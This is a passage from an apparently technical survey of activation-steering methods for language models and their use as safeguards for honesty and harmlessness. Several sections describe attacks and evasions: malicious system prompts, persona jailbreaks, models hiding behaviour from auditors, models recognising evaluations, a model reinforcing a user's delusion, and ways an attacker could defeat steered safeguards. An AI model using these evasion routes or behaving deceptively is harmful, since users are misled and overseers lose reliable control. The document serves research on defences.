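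Luo and colleagues repeated the sentiment test on Llama 8B with 1,000 openings, replacing the judge with a classifier for sentiment and the text's log-probability for fluency. At equal fluency, the repair improved both positive and negative steering. This is a fairly demanding test, because repetitive text can score well on log-probability, which would favour the unrepaired text.

The repair also allows a higher strength at the same fluency, 1.6 instead of 1.2 times the average activation length for sentiment and $\alpha=3$ instead of 2 for the evil persona. This is weak evidence of better steering, because the repair removes part of the push. In the Gaussian example with $s=1$, repair at $t_*=0.5$ reduces a push of 3 to about 2.1. Comparing concept scores at equal fluency avoids this problem.

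Matched examples show how the repair changes the text. After the opening "as a young child," the steered model got stuck in a loop, while the repaired model wrote about a fascination with the story of a disabled girl. After an opening that mentioned government plans, the steered model produced a 1 followed by a long string of zeros, while the repaired model wrote about a new railway line. The railway sentence is readable but not especially positive, so in this case the repair restored fluency more clearly than it conveyed the sentiment.

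In the feature test, one vector represented proper nouns and significant dates, and the prompt asked the model to solve a cubic equation. The model listed multiple-choice answers without the repair, but wrote a made-up history of the equation, full of dates, when the repair was applied. The repaired output fits the feature much better, though neither output solves the equation.

The experiments don't fully support the claim by Luo and colleagues, in a summary for the ICML conference, that their model can help steer "without the usual tradeoff in writing quality". Fluency for the repaired evil persona at $\alpha=3$ was 34 out of 100, the same as for the unrepaired one at $\alpha=2$. In the matched feature examples, fluency was 0.65 out of 2 with the repair and 0.56 without. The repair helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, which is also when steering did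 the most damage.

### Limits of the repair

The diffusion model processes each token separately, so it can make every activation look ordinary without making the activations consistent with one another. For example, each activation in the tenth repetition of a sentence may be quite normal on its own, and the diffusion model cannot detect the repetition.

The diffusion model also works at only one layer. Luo and colleagues trained another version on all 16 layers of Llama 1B, and its Fréchet distance at the middle layer was 0.66, against 0.55 for the single-layer model. That seems a small loss in quality for covering the whole network. They ran the sentiment test with this version, but only on activations from the middle layer.

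The training data were general web pages, while people mostly steer chatbots. Reconstruction raised the cross-entropy by 0.0860 on the chat version of Llama 8B, compared with 0.0513 on the base version. It might degrade activations from long conversations or unusual tasks more.

The computation required is a serious obstacle. Each repair runs a 3.4-billion-parameter network 19 times, while Llama 8B runs once per token. By parameter count, the repair multiplies the work for each steered token by about nine. Using fewer steps would reduce the computation, but when Luo and colleagues generated activations from pure noise, they needed about 20 steps to cover the variety of real ones.

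Denoising can also remove a change that the user wanted, if the change is rare in ordinary text. Suppose that activations form two tight clusters along the steering direction, a common one at 0 and a rare one at 4, and that steering moves an activation from 0 to 4. An exact denoiser sends noisy values above a cutoff to the rare cluster and the rest to the common one, with the cutoff set so that each cluster receives its usual share of ordinary activations. At $t_*=0.5$, about 85 percent of the edits survive if the rare cluster holds one ordinary token in 100. If it holds one in 100,000, about 36 percent survive, and the denoiser moves the rest back to 0. At $t_*=0.25$, nearly all of the edits survive in both cases.

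The evil persona is presumably rare on web pages, yet the repair left it recognisable, so this risk may be modest for broad traits. It could be larger for a narrow behaviour, such as admitting to a particular kind of mistake. Luo and colleagues suggest also giving the diffusion model the clean, unsteered activation, which might help by leaving it less to infer.

They also suggest using the diffusion model's loss to flag unusual activations. In steering, this could provide a warning before the language model writes anything. Unlike the 95 percent distance in In-Distribution Steering, it would not assume that a mean and a covariance describe the data. They have not tested how well the loss predicts damaged text.

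### Steering along a learned flow

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) combines steering and repair. Its flow model takes a written description, such as "Be helpful", along with the activation, so it needs no steering vector. To edit an activation, the method runs the flow partway toward noise with a description of the current behaviour, then back with a description of the desired one. The edit strength $\lambda$ sets how far toward noise the activation goes.

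This process adds no random noise. If the two descriptions are the same and there is no guidance, the second run undoes the first, apart from numerical error. The method can therefore preserve information about the text that the random noise Luo and colleagues add would erase.

Shi and colleagues trained one flow model for each language model, on about 270,000 examples, and compared their method with four other steering methods. The table shows the average trait score for three personas, the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative, and the AxBench score out of 2.

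| Test and model | Unsteered | Difference of means | Best other method | UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas, Llama 1B | 19.4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 72.0 |
| Personas, Qwen 1.5B | 4.1 | 28.0 | 54.7 | 77.7 |
| Personas, Qwen 7B | 5.1 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 81.8 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 1B | 64.0 | 65.3 | 72.5 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 1.5B | 54.4 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 71.4 |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen 7B | 85.9 | 81.5 | 87.7 | 90.8 |
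| AxBench, Llama 1B | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| AxBench, Qwen 1.5B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| AxBench, Qwen 7B | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

UniSteer scores highest in six of the nine rows, which is good for a single model that handles every behaviour. But the persona scores are a poor measure of damage, because they count only answers with coherence above 40 out of 100. A method could ruin half its answers and still score well on the rest. Shi and colleagues also did not test long texts, conversations with several turns or complex reasoning, where small errors have more time to build up.

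UniSteer itself depends on classifier-free guidance. Shi and colleagues blanked out some descriptions during training and guided the flow when editing. They searched for the best guidance scale separately for each model and test, from 5 to 30 on most tests and from 50 to 70 on AxBench. By comparison, image generators produce burnt colours at a scale of 14. The best scale varied with the model and the number of constraints in the prompt, and on Qwen 7B, no scale clearly improved on the unsteered model for prompts with up to five constraints. Shi and colleagues suspect that the edits disturb activations that already satisfy the constraints, especially under strong guidance. So the user still has to find a safe strength by trial, now for the guidance.

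UniSteer is also a natural place to try characteristic guidance on a language model, because it has noise levels, a noise-free endpoint, and predictions with and without the description at every level. At a scale of 50, the factor $\omega(1+\omega)$ in the mixing error is 2,550, so the error to correct may be large.

Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, use a flow without any noise. Their method, FLAS, starts at the unsteered activation and takes $N$ steps,

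$$h_{k+1}=h_k+\frac{T}{N}\,v(h_k,t_k,c),$$

where $c$ is a description of the concept and a trained network computes the velocity $v$ anew at each step. The flow time $T$ plays the part of the steering strength. If $v$ were constant, the result would be $h+Tv$, which is ordinary steering. They trained the network to make the language model produce texts that express the concept, with $T$ varying at random between 0.5 and 2. Nothing in the training directly rewards ordinary activations.

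On AxBench concepts that were not in the training data, FLAS at $T=2$ scored 1.015 with Gemma 2 2B, while simply describing the concept in the prompt scored 0.762. With Gemma 2 9B the scores were much closer, at 1.113 and 1.091. (Each paper uses its own judge and concepts for AxBench, so scores from different papers aren't comparable.)

Several steps worked better than one. On the smaller model, the score was 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three, and going to ten added almost nothing. Early steps pointed in quite different directions from late ones. The total push also differed a lot between tokens. The average cosine between the pushes for two tokens was 0.29, where a fixed vector would give 1. This is good evidence that the best push depends on the current state, at least for a network free to choose any push.

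FLAS also tolerated higher strengths than older methods. On Gemma 2 9B, instruction-following and fluency remained high through $T=4$, twice the longest flow time in training, while difference-of-means steering and two other methods collapsed. But on the 2B model at $T=4$, fluency was about 0.85 out of 2, even though the concept score was still rising. Without a term in the training loss that keeps the pushes for different concepts apart, fluency fell to about 0.2.

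### Curveball steering

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) bends the path with a much simpler tool, kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis finds the straight directions along which data vary most. The kernel version does the same after adding products of the original numbers. For an activation with two entries $a$ and $b$, a kernel of degree 2 also uses $a^2$, $ab$ and $b^2$. A straight line in this larger space can correspond to a curve in the original one.

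Raval and colleagues keep 20 components. Let $\phi$ map an activation to these components, let $\psi$ be an approximate map back, and let $\hat z$ be the direction between the averages of the two classes among the components. The steered activation is

$$h'=\psi\big(\phi(h)+\alpha\hat z\big)+\big[h-\psi(\phi(h))\big].$$

The bracketed term adds back the part of the activation that the 20 components don't capture, so $\alpha=0$ leaves the activation unchanged. Adding it back can also put the result off the manifold, because this remainder comes from one point and is added to a different one.

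The first test of Curveball used artificial data, with two classes of points on patches of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The sphere's radius was $10/\kappa$, where $\kappa$ is the curvature. Straight steering and Curveball performed about equally well when $\kappa$ was below 2. When $\kappa$ was above about 8, straight steering moved points far from the surface, while Curveball kept them closer to it.

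This control doesn't separate the effect of curvature from the effect of the push's size. At $\kappa=20$ the radius is 0.5, and strengths went up to 20, so a straight push could be 40 times as long as the radius and would overshoot a target of any shape. Curveball could not overshoot in this way because its map back was a weighted average of training points, which stays within the range of those points however large $\alpha$ is. This limit is useful, but it doesn't require a curved path. For the language models, Raval and colleagues describe a different map back, a form of regression without this guarantee.

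Their evidence that real activations are curved has a similar weakness. They trained small networks to compress activations, then divided the length of the shortest path between two activations by the straight-line distance between their compressed codes. They take ratios far from 1 as evidence of curvature. But the path is measured in the units of activation space and the straight line in the units of the codes. If decompressing multiplied every code by 5, the ratio would be 5 even in a flat space.

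The tests on language models used Llama 3.2 1B and Phi 3.5 mini, which has just under four billion parameters. For four behaviours, the models chose between two answers, and the table gives the largest increase in the probability of the matching one, in percentage points. For four traits, a language model scored open-ended answers from 0 to 100, and the table gives the increase in that score. (A corrigible model accepts being corrected or shut down.)

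| | Llama, Curveball | Llama, straight | Phi, Curveball | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

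Curveball did better than straight steering on seven of the eight fixed-choice comparisons. On open-ended text, its average gain was smaller than straight steering's on Llama (28 points versus 49) but larger on Phi (91 versus 80). Raval and colleagues suggest that open-ended answers involve many more dimensions, which may change the geometry.

They also found that the same $\alpha$ moved some activations farther than others. Part of Curveball's advantage may therefore come from adapting the strength to each activation, which contextual steering does without a curved path.

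With 2,000 stored activations, comparing each new activation with all of them adds only about 1 percent to the computation of a one-billion-parameter model. Curveball was designed to prevent degraded text by keeping activations on-manifold, but these experiments measure only how strongly the behaviour appears, and not whether the text stays fluent. Plotting trait scores against fluency, as Luo and colleagues did, would test whether the curved path prevents any of this degradation.

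## Steering as a safeguard against dishonest and harmful answers

A developer could leave a steering vector on permanently so that a model stays honest even when someone tells it to lie. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave each model a malicious system prompt (the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message) that made it less honest or less compassionate. Steering restored much of the lost honesty and compassion, but some settings also made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. The text lost little fluency, so the damage could be easy to miss.

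### Three rules for correcting an activation

In the honesty test, the system prompt gives the model a job and describes a mistake it made, such as missing a security hole in a code review. It then tells the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect, and the affected user asks about it. To build a steering vector, Herbster and colleagues collected the model's own honest and dishonest answers to 50 such scenarios, averaged the activations over each answer, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. They built a second vector the same way from compassionate and dismissive replies to 50 emotional messages.

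The classifier supplies a direction $\hat v$ of length 1 and a boundary $m$ along it. An activation's position along the direction is its projection, $\rho=h\cdot\hat v$. Let $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ be the average projections of the good and bad answers, and $\sigma_+$ the standard deviation of the good ones. Herbster and colleagues compared three rules:

- Fixed addition moves every token by $\alpha(\mu_+-\mu_-)$ along $\hat v$.
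- The target rule moves every token below the boundary to the same position, $\mu_++\alpha\sigma_+$, and leaves the rest alone.
- The mirror rule moves a token below the boundary by $2\alpha(m-\rho)$ and also leaves the rest alone. At $\alpha=1$ the token ends up as far above the boundary as it was below it.

Suppose that dishonest answers average 0, honest ones average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and the boundary is at 2. The table shows where three tokens end up at the strengths that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty on Llama:

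| Original position | Fixed, $\alpha=4$ | Target, $\alpha=36$ | Mirror, $\alpha=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 40 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 17.9 | 40 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 21 | 5 | 5 |

The target and mirror rules limit which tokens move, but at these strengths they don't keep the moved tokens near the honest average of 4. The overshoot of 36 standard deviations is probably less extreme than it sounds, because $\sigma_+$ comes from averages over whole answers, which vary less than single tokens. The target rule also has a jump at the boundary, where a token at 1.9 moves to 40 but one at 2.1 stays in place. The mirror rule has no jump because its push shrinks to zero at the boundary.

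Like earlier methods that set the strength for each input, these two rules leave alone tokens that need no correction. They add almost no computation. Llama took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without them.

### Honesty, fluency and general ability

A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty or compassion and, separately, for coherence, which here meant mainly fluency, structure and grammar. Leaving out the mistake counted as dishonest, so a model couldn't earn a high honesty score with an empty answer. For each rule, Herbster and colleagues looked for the layer and strength that gave the most honesty or compassion while keeping at least 90 percent of normal coherence. These are the results on Llama, whose MMLU accuracy without steering was 82:

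| | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instruction, unsteered | 93 | 95 | – | 81 | 94 | – |
| Malicious instruction, unsteered | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Malicious, fixed addition | 75 | 89 | about 69 | 78 | 87 | about 75 |
| Malicious, target rule | 77 | 87 | 66 | 75 | 91 | 78 |
| Malicious, mirror rule | 62 | 89 | 79 | 71 | 95 | 82 |

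(The MMLU scores come from ordinary exam questions with the same steering switched on.)

Steering that restored more honesty also lowered MMLU accuracy more. Fixed addition and the target rule restored about three quarters of the honesty that the malicious instruction had removed, but they lowered accuracy by 13 and 16 points. The mirror rule restored a little over half and lowered accuracy by only 3 points. Coherence was between 87 and 89 for all three, so a developer who checked only coherence would have missed the difference in accuracy.

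Herbster and colleagues attribute the target rule's loss to the position of the boundary. In Llama, tokens from ordinary questions lie around or below the honesty boundary, so the rule corrects text that has nothing to do with honesty. The target rule's jump makes this worse, because it moves a token just below the boundary the full distance, while the mirror rule hardly moves it. On Qwen, the target rule lost less than one point, but fixed addition restored the most honesty, scoring 80 compared with 66 for the target rule and 54 for the mirror rule, so no single rule was best on both models.

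The gap between fluency and ability was even wider in a later test on toxicity. With fixed addition at $\alpha=3$, Llama's answers under a hostile system prompt scored 85 for being non-toxic and 90.5 for coherence. On ordinary requests, with the model steered at the same strength but at a slightly later layer, its answers won only 6 percent of comparisons with the unsteered model's, where 50 percent would mean no loss. With the target and mirror rules, the win rate stayed between 44 and 53 percent at every strength.

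Longer answers can be another warning sign. With fixed addition toward compassion, Llama's answers grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 once $\alpha$ reached 4, twice the strength that Herbster and colleagues chose. The program cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, so many probably reached that limit. Answers did not lengthen this way in the honesty test or on Qwen, so a stable length doesn't prove that steering is harmless.

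Some damage appears only in longer conversations. Over ten exchanges with a simulated user in distress, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 to 18 percent with fixed addition but stayed flat with the mirror rule. Replies stayed compassionate under all three rules, so the compassion score alone would not have revealed the repetition.

Much of the benefit depends on steering the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens that Llama generated, the honesty score reached only 38 to 42. They suggest that steering the prompt weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to answer. Steering the prompt might also weaken legitimate instructions there, which the honesty and fluency scores would not show.

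### Honesty on unfamiliar tests

The honesty vector also worked in situations unlike its training scenarios. MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its stated beliefs under pressure. On this benchmark, steering raised Llama's share of honest answers from 54 percent to 81 percent with the target rule, 77 percent with fixed addition and 76 percent with the mirror rule. Qwen's share rose from 63 percent to between 76 and 79 percent.

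Herbster and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which made it behave badly on unrelated topics too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The vector from the original model still worked, raising the MASK score from 46 to 79 percent with the target rule. This is encouraging because a developer could extract the vector from a trusted version of a model and use it on later ones. However, steering toward honesty did less to fix other bad behavior. The share of misaligned answers to other questions fell from 41 percent to 24 with the target rule and 21 with the mirror rule.

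In a text version of the game *Among Us*, two impostors lie to the other players, who try to identify them. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the impostors toward honesty, the other players' win rate rose from 49 percent to 95 percent with the target rule and to 80 percent with the mirror rule. They attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, neither rule causes a measurable loss of ability. That explanation is reasonable for the mirror rule, but the target rule lowered the same model's MMLU score by 16 points with the same vector, so some of the extra wins under that rule may have come from the impostors' reduced ability rather than their honesty.

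Steering may be easier to justify as a tool for auditors. In AuditBench, developers train a model to hide some behaviour, and an investigator program tries to discover it. With the honesty vector as one of its tools, the investigator succeeded in 83 to 91 percent of cases, compared with 42 to 44 percent without steering. Garbled answers are a much smaller problem for an investigator, which can discard them and sample again, than for a user who needs help.

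### A floor along the assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a gentler correction that only stops activations from falling below a set value. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, from reviewers to ghosts, and recorded the average activation for each. The assistant axis is the average activation when the model answers as its usual self, minus the average over the characters.

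A model can drift along this axis without anyone attacking it. In simulated conversations, models stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding or writing, but moved away from that end when the simulated user talked through emotional problems or pressed the model about its own awareness. Models that were further away in one reply tended to answer a harmful question more often in the next (a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). The axis does not measure harm itself, though, because the characters "angel" and "demon" lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

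Activation capping applies the rule

$$h\leftarrow h-v\,\min(h\cdot v-\tau,\;0),$$

where $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the floor. With $\tau=2$, an activation at 0 moves to 2, and one at 5 stays at 5. This is the same as the mirror rule with its boundary at $\tau$ and $\alpha=0.5$. At the strength that Herbster and colleagues chose for honesty, the mirror rule moves a token eight times as far. On the other hand, they steered one layer, while Lu and colleagues capped 8 neighbouring layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama.

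Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, which is close to the assistant's average. The cap therefore never pushes an activation past the assistant's usual position along this axis. This limits the push in advance, but the resulting activation could still be unusual in other directions. Finding the best percentile and layers also required a search.

A test of capping on Qwen and Llama used 1,100 prompts that ask the model to adopt a persona willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, such prompts succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time across the three models. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, knowledge, arithmetic and emotional intelligence. This looks like a better tradeoff than fixed addition achieved in the honesty test, though the two experiments used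 different attacks and benchmarks. But more than a quarter of the attacks would still succeed after a 60 percent reduction from those starting rates.

Lu and colleagues also replayed several long conversations with capping on. In one, unsteered Qwen had told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." The capped model answered more cautiously and did not reinforce the delusion. These examples suggest that capping can change what the model tells the user without degrading the text, but there are only a handful of them.

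### Benchmarks that miss incoherent text

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues presented in 2025, apply difference-of-means steering to character traits such as sycophancy or malice. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can extract a persona vector from a written description of the trait. Subtracting the vector suppresses the trait. A developer can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that training no longer has to shift the model in that direction to fit the data.

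Standard benchmarks may not show how much persona vectors damage a model. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward and away from six personas. MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5 percent for every persona except the one that makes things up, even at strengths where the models could no longer write coherent text.

Other common measures also did not reveal the collapse in coherence. Perplexity had no clear relation to coherence. Scores on an instruction-following test declined only modestly, and coherence collapsed at lower steering strengths than that decline would suggest. Coherence fell faster when steering pushed the model toward an extreme persona than away from one. This favors safeguards that suppress a trait, although suppressing one too strongly still degraded the text.

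(Their coherence score also counts made-up information as a fault, so for the persona that makes things up, part of the decline is the trait itself.)

Herbster and colleagues found the reverse, with MMLU scores falling 16 points while the text stayed fluent. One possible reason is where each group steered. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response, whereas Herbster and colleagues also steered the question. If Izawa and colleagues used that response-only method on MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, steering had little chance to affect it. A multiple-choice answer also ends before errors can build up from one sentence to the next. Whatever the reason, a developer can't infer either measurement from the other.

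Izawa and colleagues suspect that adding a vector to the residual stream also amplifies information unrelated to the persona. In each model, they found three attention heads (parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) that account for much of the persona's effect. Steering only these heads kept the text more coherent while still producing the trait. This method is promising for steering style and character, but honesty may depend on more of the network.

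### When broken text counts as safe

Incoherent answers can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B with a vector that makes harmful answers more likely and gave it 313 harmful requests at each of several steering strengths. They counted an answer as coherent if a judge scored it above 50 out of 100.

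| $\alpha$ | Coherent answers | Coherent and harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.32% |
| 3 | 20.13% | 12.78% |
| 5 | 1.28% | 0% |

At $\alpha=2.5$, 37.38 percent of the answers were both coherent and harmful. The harm rate was lower at $\alpha=5$, but only 4 of the 313 answers were coherent, so the lower rate is not evidence that steering became safe again. The example that Cao and colleagues give from this strength begins with stray formatting markers rather than a refusal.

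Among coherent answers, the harmful share rose from 1 in 313 at $\alpha=1$ to 40 in 63, or 63 percent, at $\alpha=3$, even though the overall rate of harmful answers was by then well below its peak.

This experiment made the model worse on purpose, but the same mistake is easy to make when testing a safeguard. If steering toward refusal reduces harmful answers from 50 to 5 percent, the harm rate doesn't show whether the model now refuses the other 45 percent of requests or answers them with nonsense. Honesty tests that only look for false statements have a similar weakness, because a model can pass them by stating nothing. Herbster and colleagues avoided this weakness in their scenarios by requiring the model to disclose a particular fact.

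### Models that recover mid-answer

A safeguard can also fail because the model stops following the steering. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes breaks off a steered answer and starts again while the steering is still active. In one example, the researchers asked the model about calculating probabilities while steering it toward a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. A judge scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

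Steered models rarely restart an answer and improve it. In a test of five models, each was steered with features unrelated to the question, at strengths where first attempts scored about 30 on average. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its answers and improved in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8 percent. The rate was below 1 percent for the four smaller models. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Recovery was most common slightly below the calibrated strength, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering leaves the model unable to write a correction.

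The model does not seem to need any special awareness of the steering to detect that its answer has gone off topic. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening, reading that text was enough to make it restart 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, versus 2 to 3 percent for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95 percent of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded.

It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. A steered continuation scored 8.7 on average with no opening text and 30.4 after a relevant opening as long as the model's correction. Text that followed the model's own correction scored 54.5, so recent relevant text accounts for only about half of the improvement. Switching off 26 sparse-autoencoder features associated with self-correction reduced restarts by a quarter, while switching off random features did not reduce recovery.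 This suggests that the 26 features contribute to self-correction.

A model's resistance to steering might protect it from an attacker who tampers with its activations, but it might also undo a developer's steering toward honesty. This resistance is easy to increase. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track if it went off topic raised its recovery rate from 3.8 to 14.8 percent. Someone who wanted to defeat a steered safeguard could try a similar instruction.

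But these experiments steered the model toward irrelevant subjects, which made its answers obviously wrong. An honest answer stays on topic, so the model may be much less likely to restart it. The researchers leave steering toward honesty and other safety-related behaviour to future work. They also counted only explicit restarts, so the 3.8 percent figure may miss subtler forms of recovery.

### Will steering stop working on stronger models?

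The essay *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* argues that developers should already be preparing for simple steering to fail. A model can recover from weak steering, and strong steering damages its abilities. If more capable models can recover from stronger steering but are still damaged at about the same strength, the range of usable strengths will shrink until none works.

The essay's main concern is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Developers sometimes steer against this recognition so that the model behaves as it would in real use. In effect, they try to make it believe something false, and the essay's experiment tried the same with a simple fact. Gemma 3 models of several sizes had to say what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon) while being steered with the difference between activations for "owl" and "hawk". Smaller models began to answer "owl" while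 they could still solve simple coding problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two more questions, tested on the three smaller models, the range of steering strengths that produced a wrong answer without incoherence also shrank as model size increased.

Commenters objected that a vector from a single pair of words is about the simplest kind of steering, and that better vectors, or steering more layers at once, might keep working as models grow. One had tested a method that uses the model's weights, on Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters, and found no clear limit. The essay's author replied that safety would then depend on researchers continually finding better methods as models improve, which is worse than having one that lasts.

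The author also suspects that a well-known fact is unusually hard to override because a larger model can store it redundantly across many layers. That would explain much of the difficulty, and honesty or tone may be easier to steer. The capability test had only five coding questions, so the exact width of the usable range is uncertain.

The experiments on Llama 3.3 70B count against the strongest version of the argument. This model recovered from irrelevant steering more often than any other in the resistance tests, yet Herbster and colleagues still restored much of its honesty, and Lu and colleagues made it safer by capping. However, Llama 3.3 70B dates from December 2024 and is far weaker than current models. Such experiments are scarce on current models because outside researchers can't access the activations of closed models.

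### Prompting as the baseline

A developer who wants honest answers can also ask for them in the prompt. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares prompting with steering on goals at three levels, from broad to specific. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting had a combined score of about 3.0 at every level. A trained steering vector nearly matched it on broad goals, at 2.94, but fell to 1.72 on the most specific ones. The difference-of-means vector fell from 2.76 to 0.07. These drops are a serious problem for a safeguard against one particular kind of deception, but less so for one that promotes honesty in general.

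Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason inside the network. They ran the same answer with and without a steering instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations, which shows how far the instruction moves each token. It moved some tokens a lot and others hardly at all, unlike a fixed vector. They then trained a rule to imitate this pattern:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,\max(0,\;w\cdot h+b)\,v.$$

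The mirror rule and activation capping both have this form, with $w=-v$ and $b$ equal to the boundary. Heyman and Vandeputte instead learn $w$ and $b$ from successful prompting. Their rule compared well with prompting on two of three benchmarks, so part of steering's disadvantage relative to prompting seems to come from pushing every token equally. *One Token Can Be Enough* also finds that steering only a few tokens often keeps much of the control and preserves more of the model's general ability.

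*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) tested activation steering on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Steering raised perplexity in 9 of 12 tests. The paper's alternative uses a predictor of the model's later behaviour to guide the text the model generates. At strengths that spoiled less than 10 percent of the outputs, the two methods changed behaviour by similar amounts.

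Prompting is a weak safeguard when an attacker can write prompts too. In the experiment by Herbster and colleagues, the honest system prompt scored 93 on Llama and the best steering rule scored 77, but a developer can't count on the honest prompt if an attacker has replaced it. A fairer comparison would leave the malicious prompt in place and add an instruction to be honest after it, but their results don't include this baseline. If the added instruction worked as well as steering, it would be the easier choice, since it doesn't require access to activations or a search for a layer to steer.

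### What a developer would have to show

Before relying on steering as a safeguard, a developer would have to show that the model behaves well, writes coherently and keeps its abilities, all at the same layer and strength. The developer should also choose that setting on one set of prompts and report results on another. Lu and colleagues chose their cap using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks that they reported, and Herbster and colleagues seem to have chosen their settings on the test scenarios, so both methods may do somewhat worse on new prompts.

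Hard inputs matter most in testing a safeguard, because those are where it intervenes. The mirror rule's good MMLU score comes from ordinary exam questions, many of which the rule may barely affect, so the score is evidence that the safeguard does little harm when there is nothing to correct. A harder test would ask the same questions under the malicious system prompt, or have a capped model solve a real problem midway through a conversation that has drifted. For honesty, the best test would require both candour and skill, for example by asking the model to explain a bug it introduced and tried to hide.

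Developers should sort the steered model's answers into harmful, safe and broken, and count the broken ones as failures. A refusal is safe if the request was dangerous, but a failure if the request was harmless. The tests should include long conversations, because repetition builds up over several replies. They should also run the same attacks on a model that is prompted instead of steered, for comparison.

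They should also include attackers who know how the safeguard works. The target and mirror rules leave tokens above the boundary unchanged, so an attacker could search for prompts that produce dishonest answers while keeping the activations above it. Capping is vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

The number of test prompts limits how low a failure rate these tests can establish. Herbster and colleagues used 112 honesty scenarios and 40 emotional messages. Even if a safeguard passed every one, its true failure rate could still be as high as 2.6 percent for honesty scenarios and 7.2 percent for emotional messages, at 95 percent confidence. To show that it fails less than once in 1,000 hard prompts, a developer would need to test about 3,000 of them without a failure.
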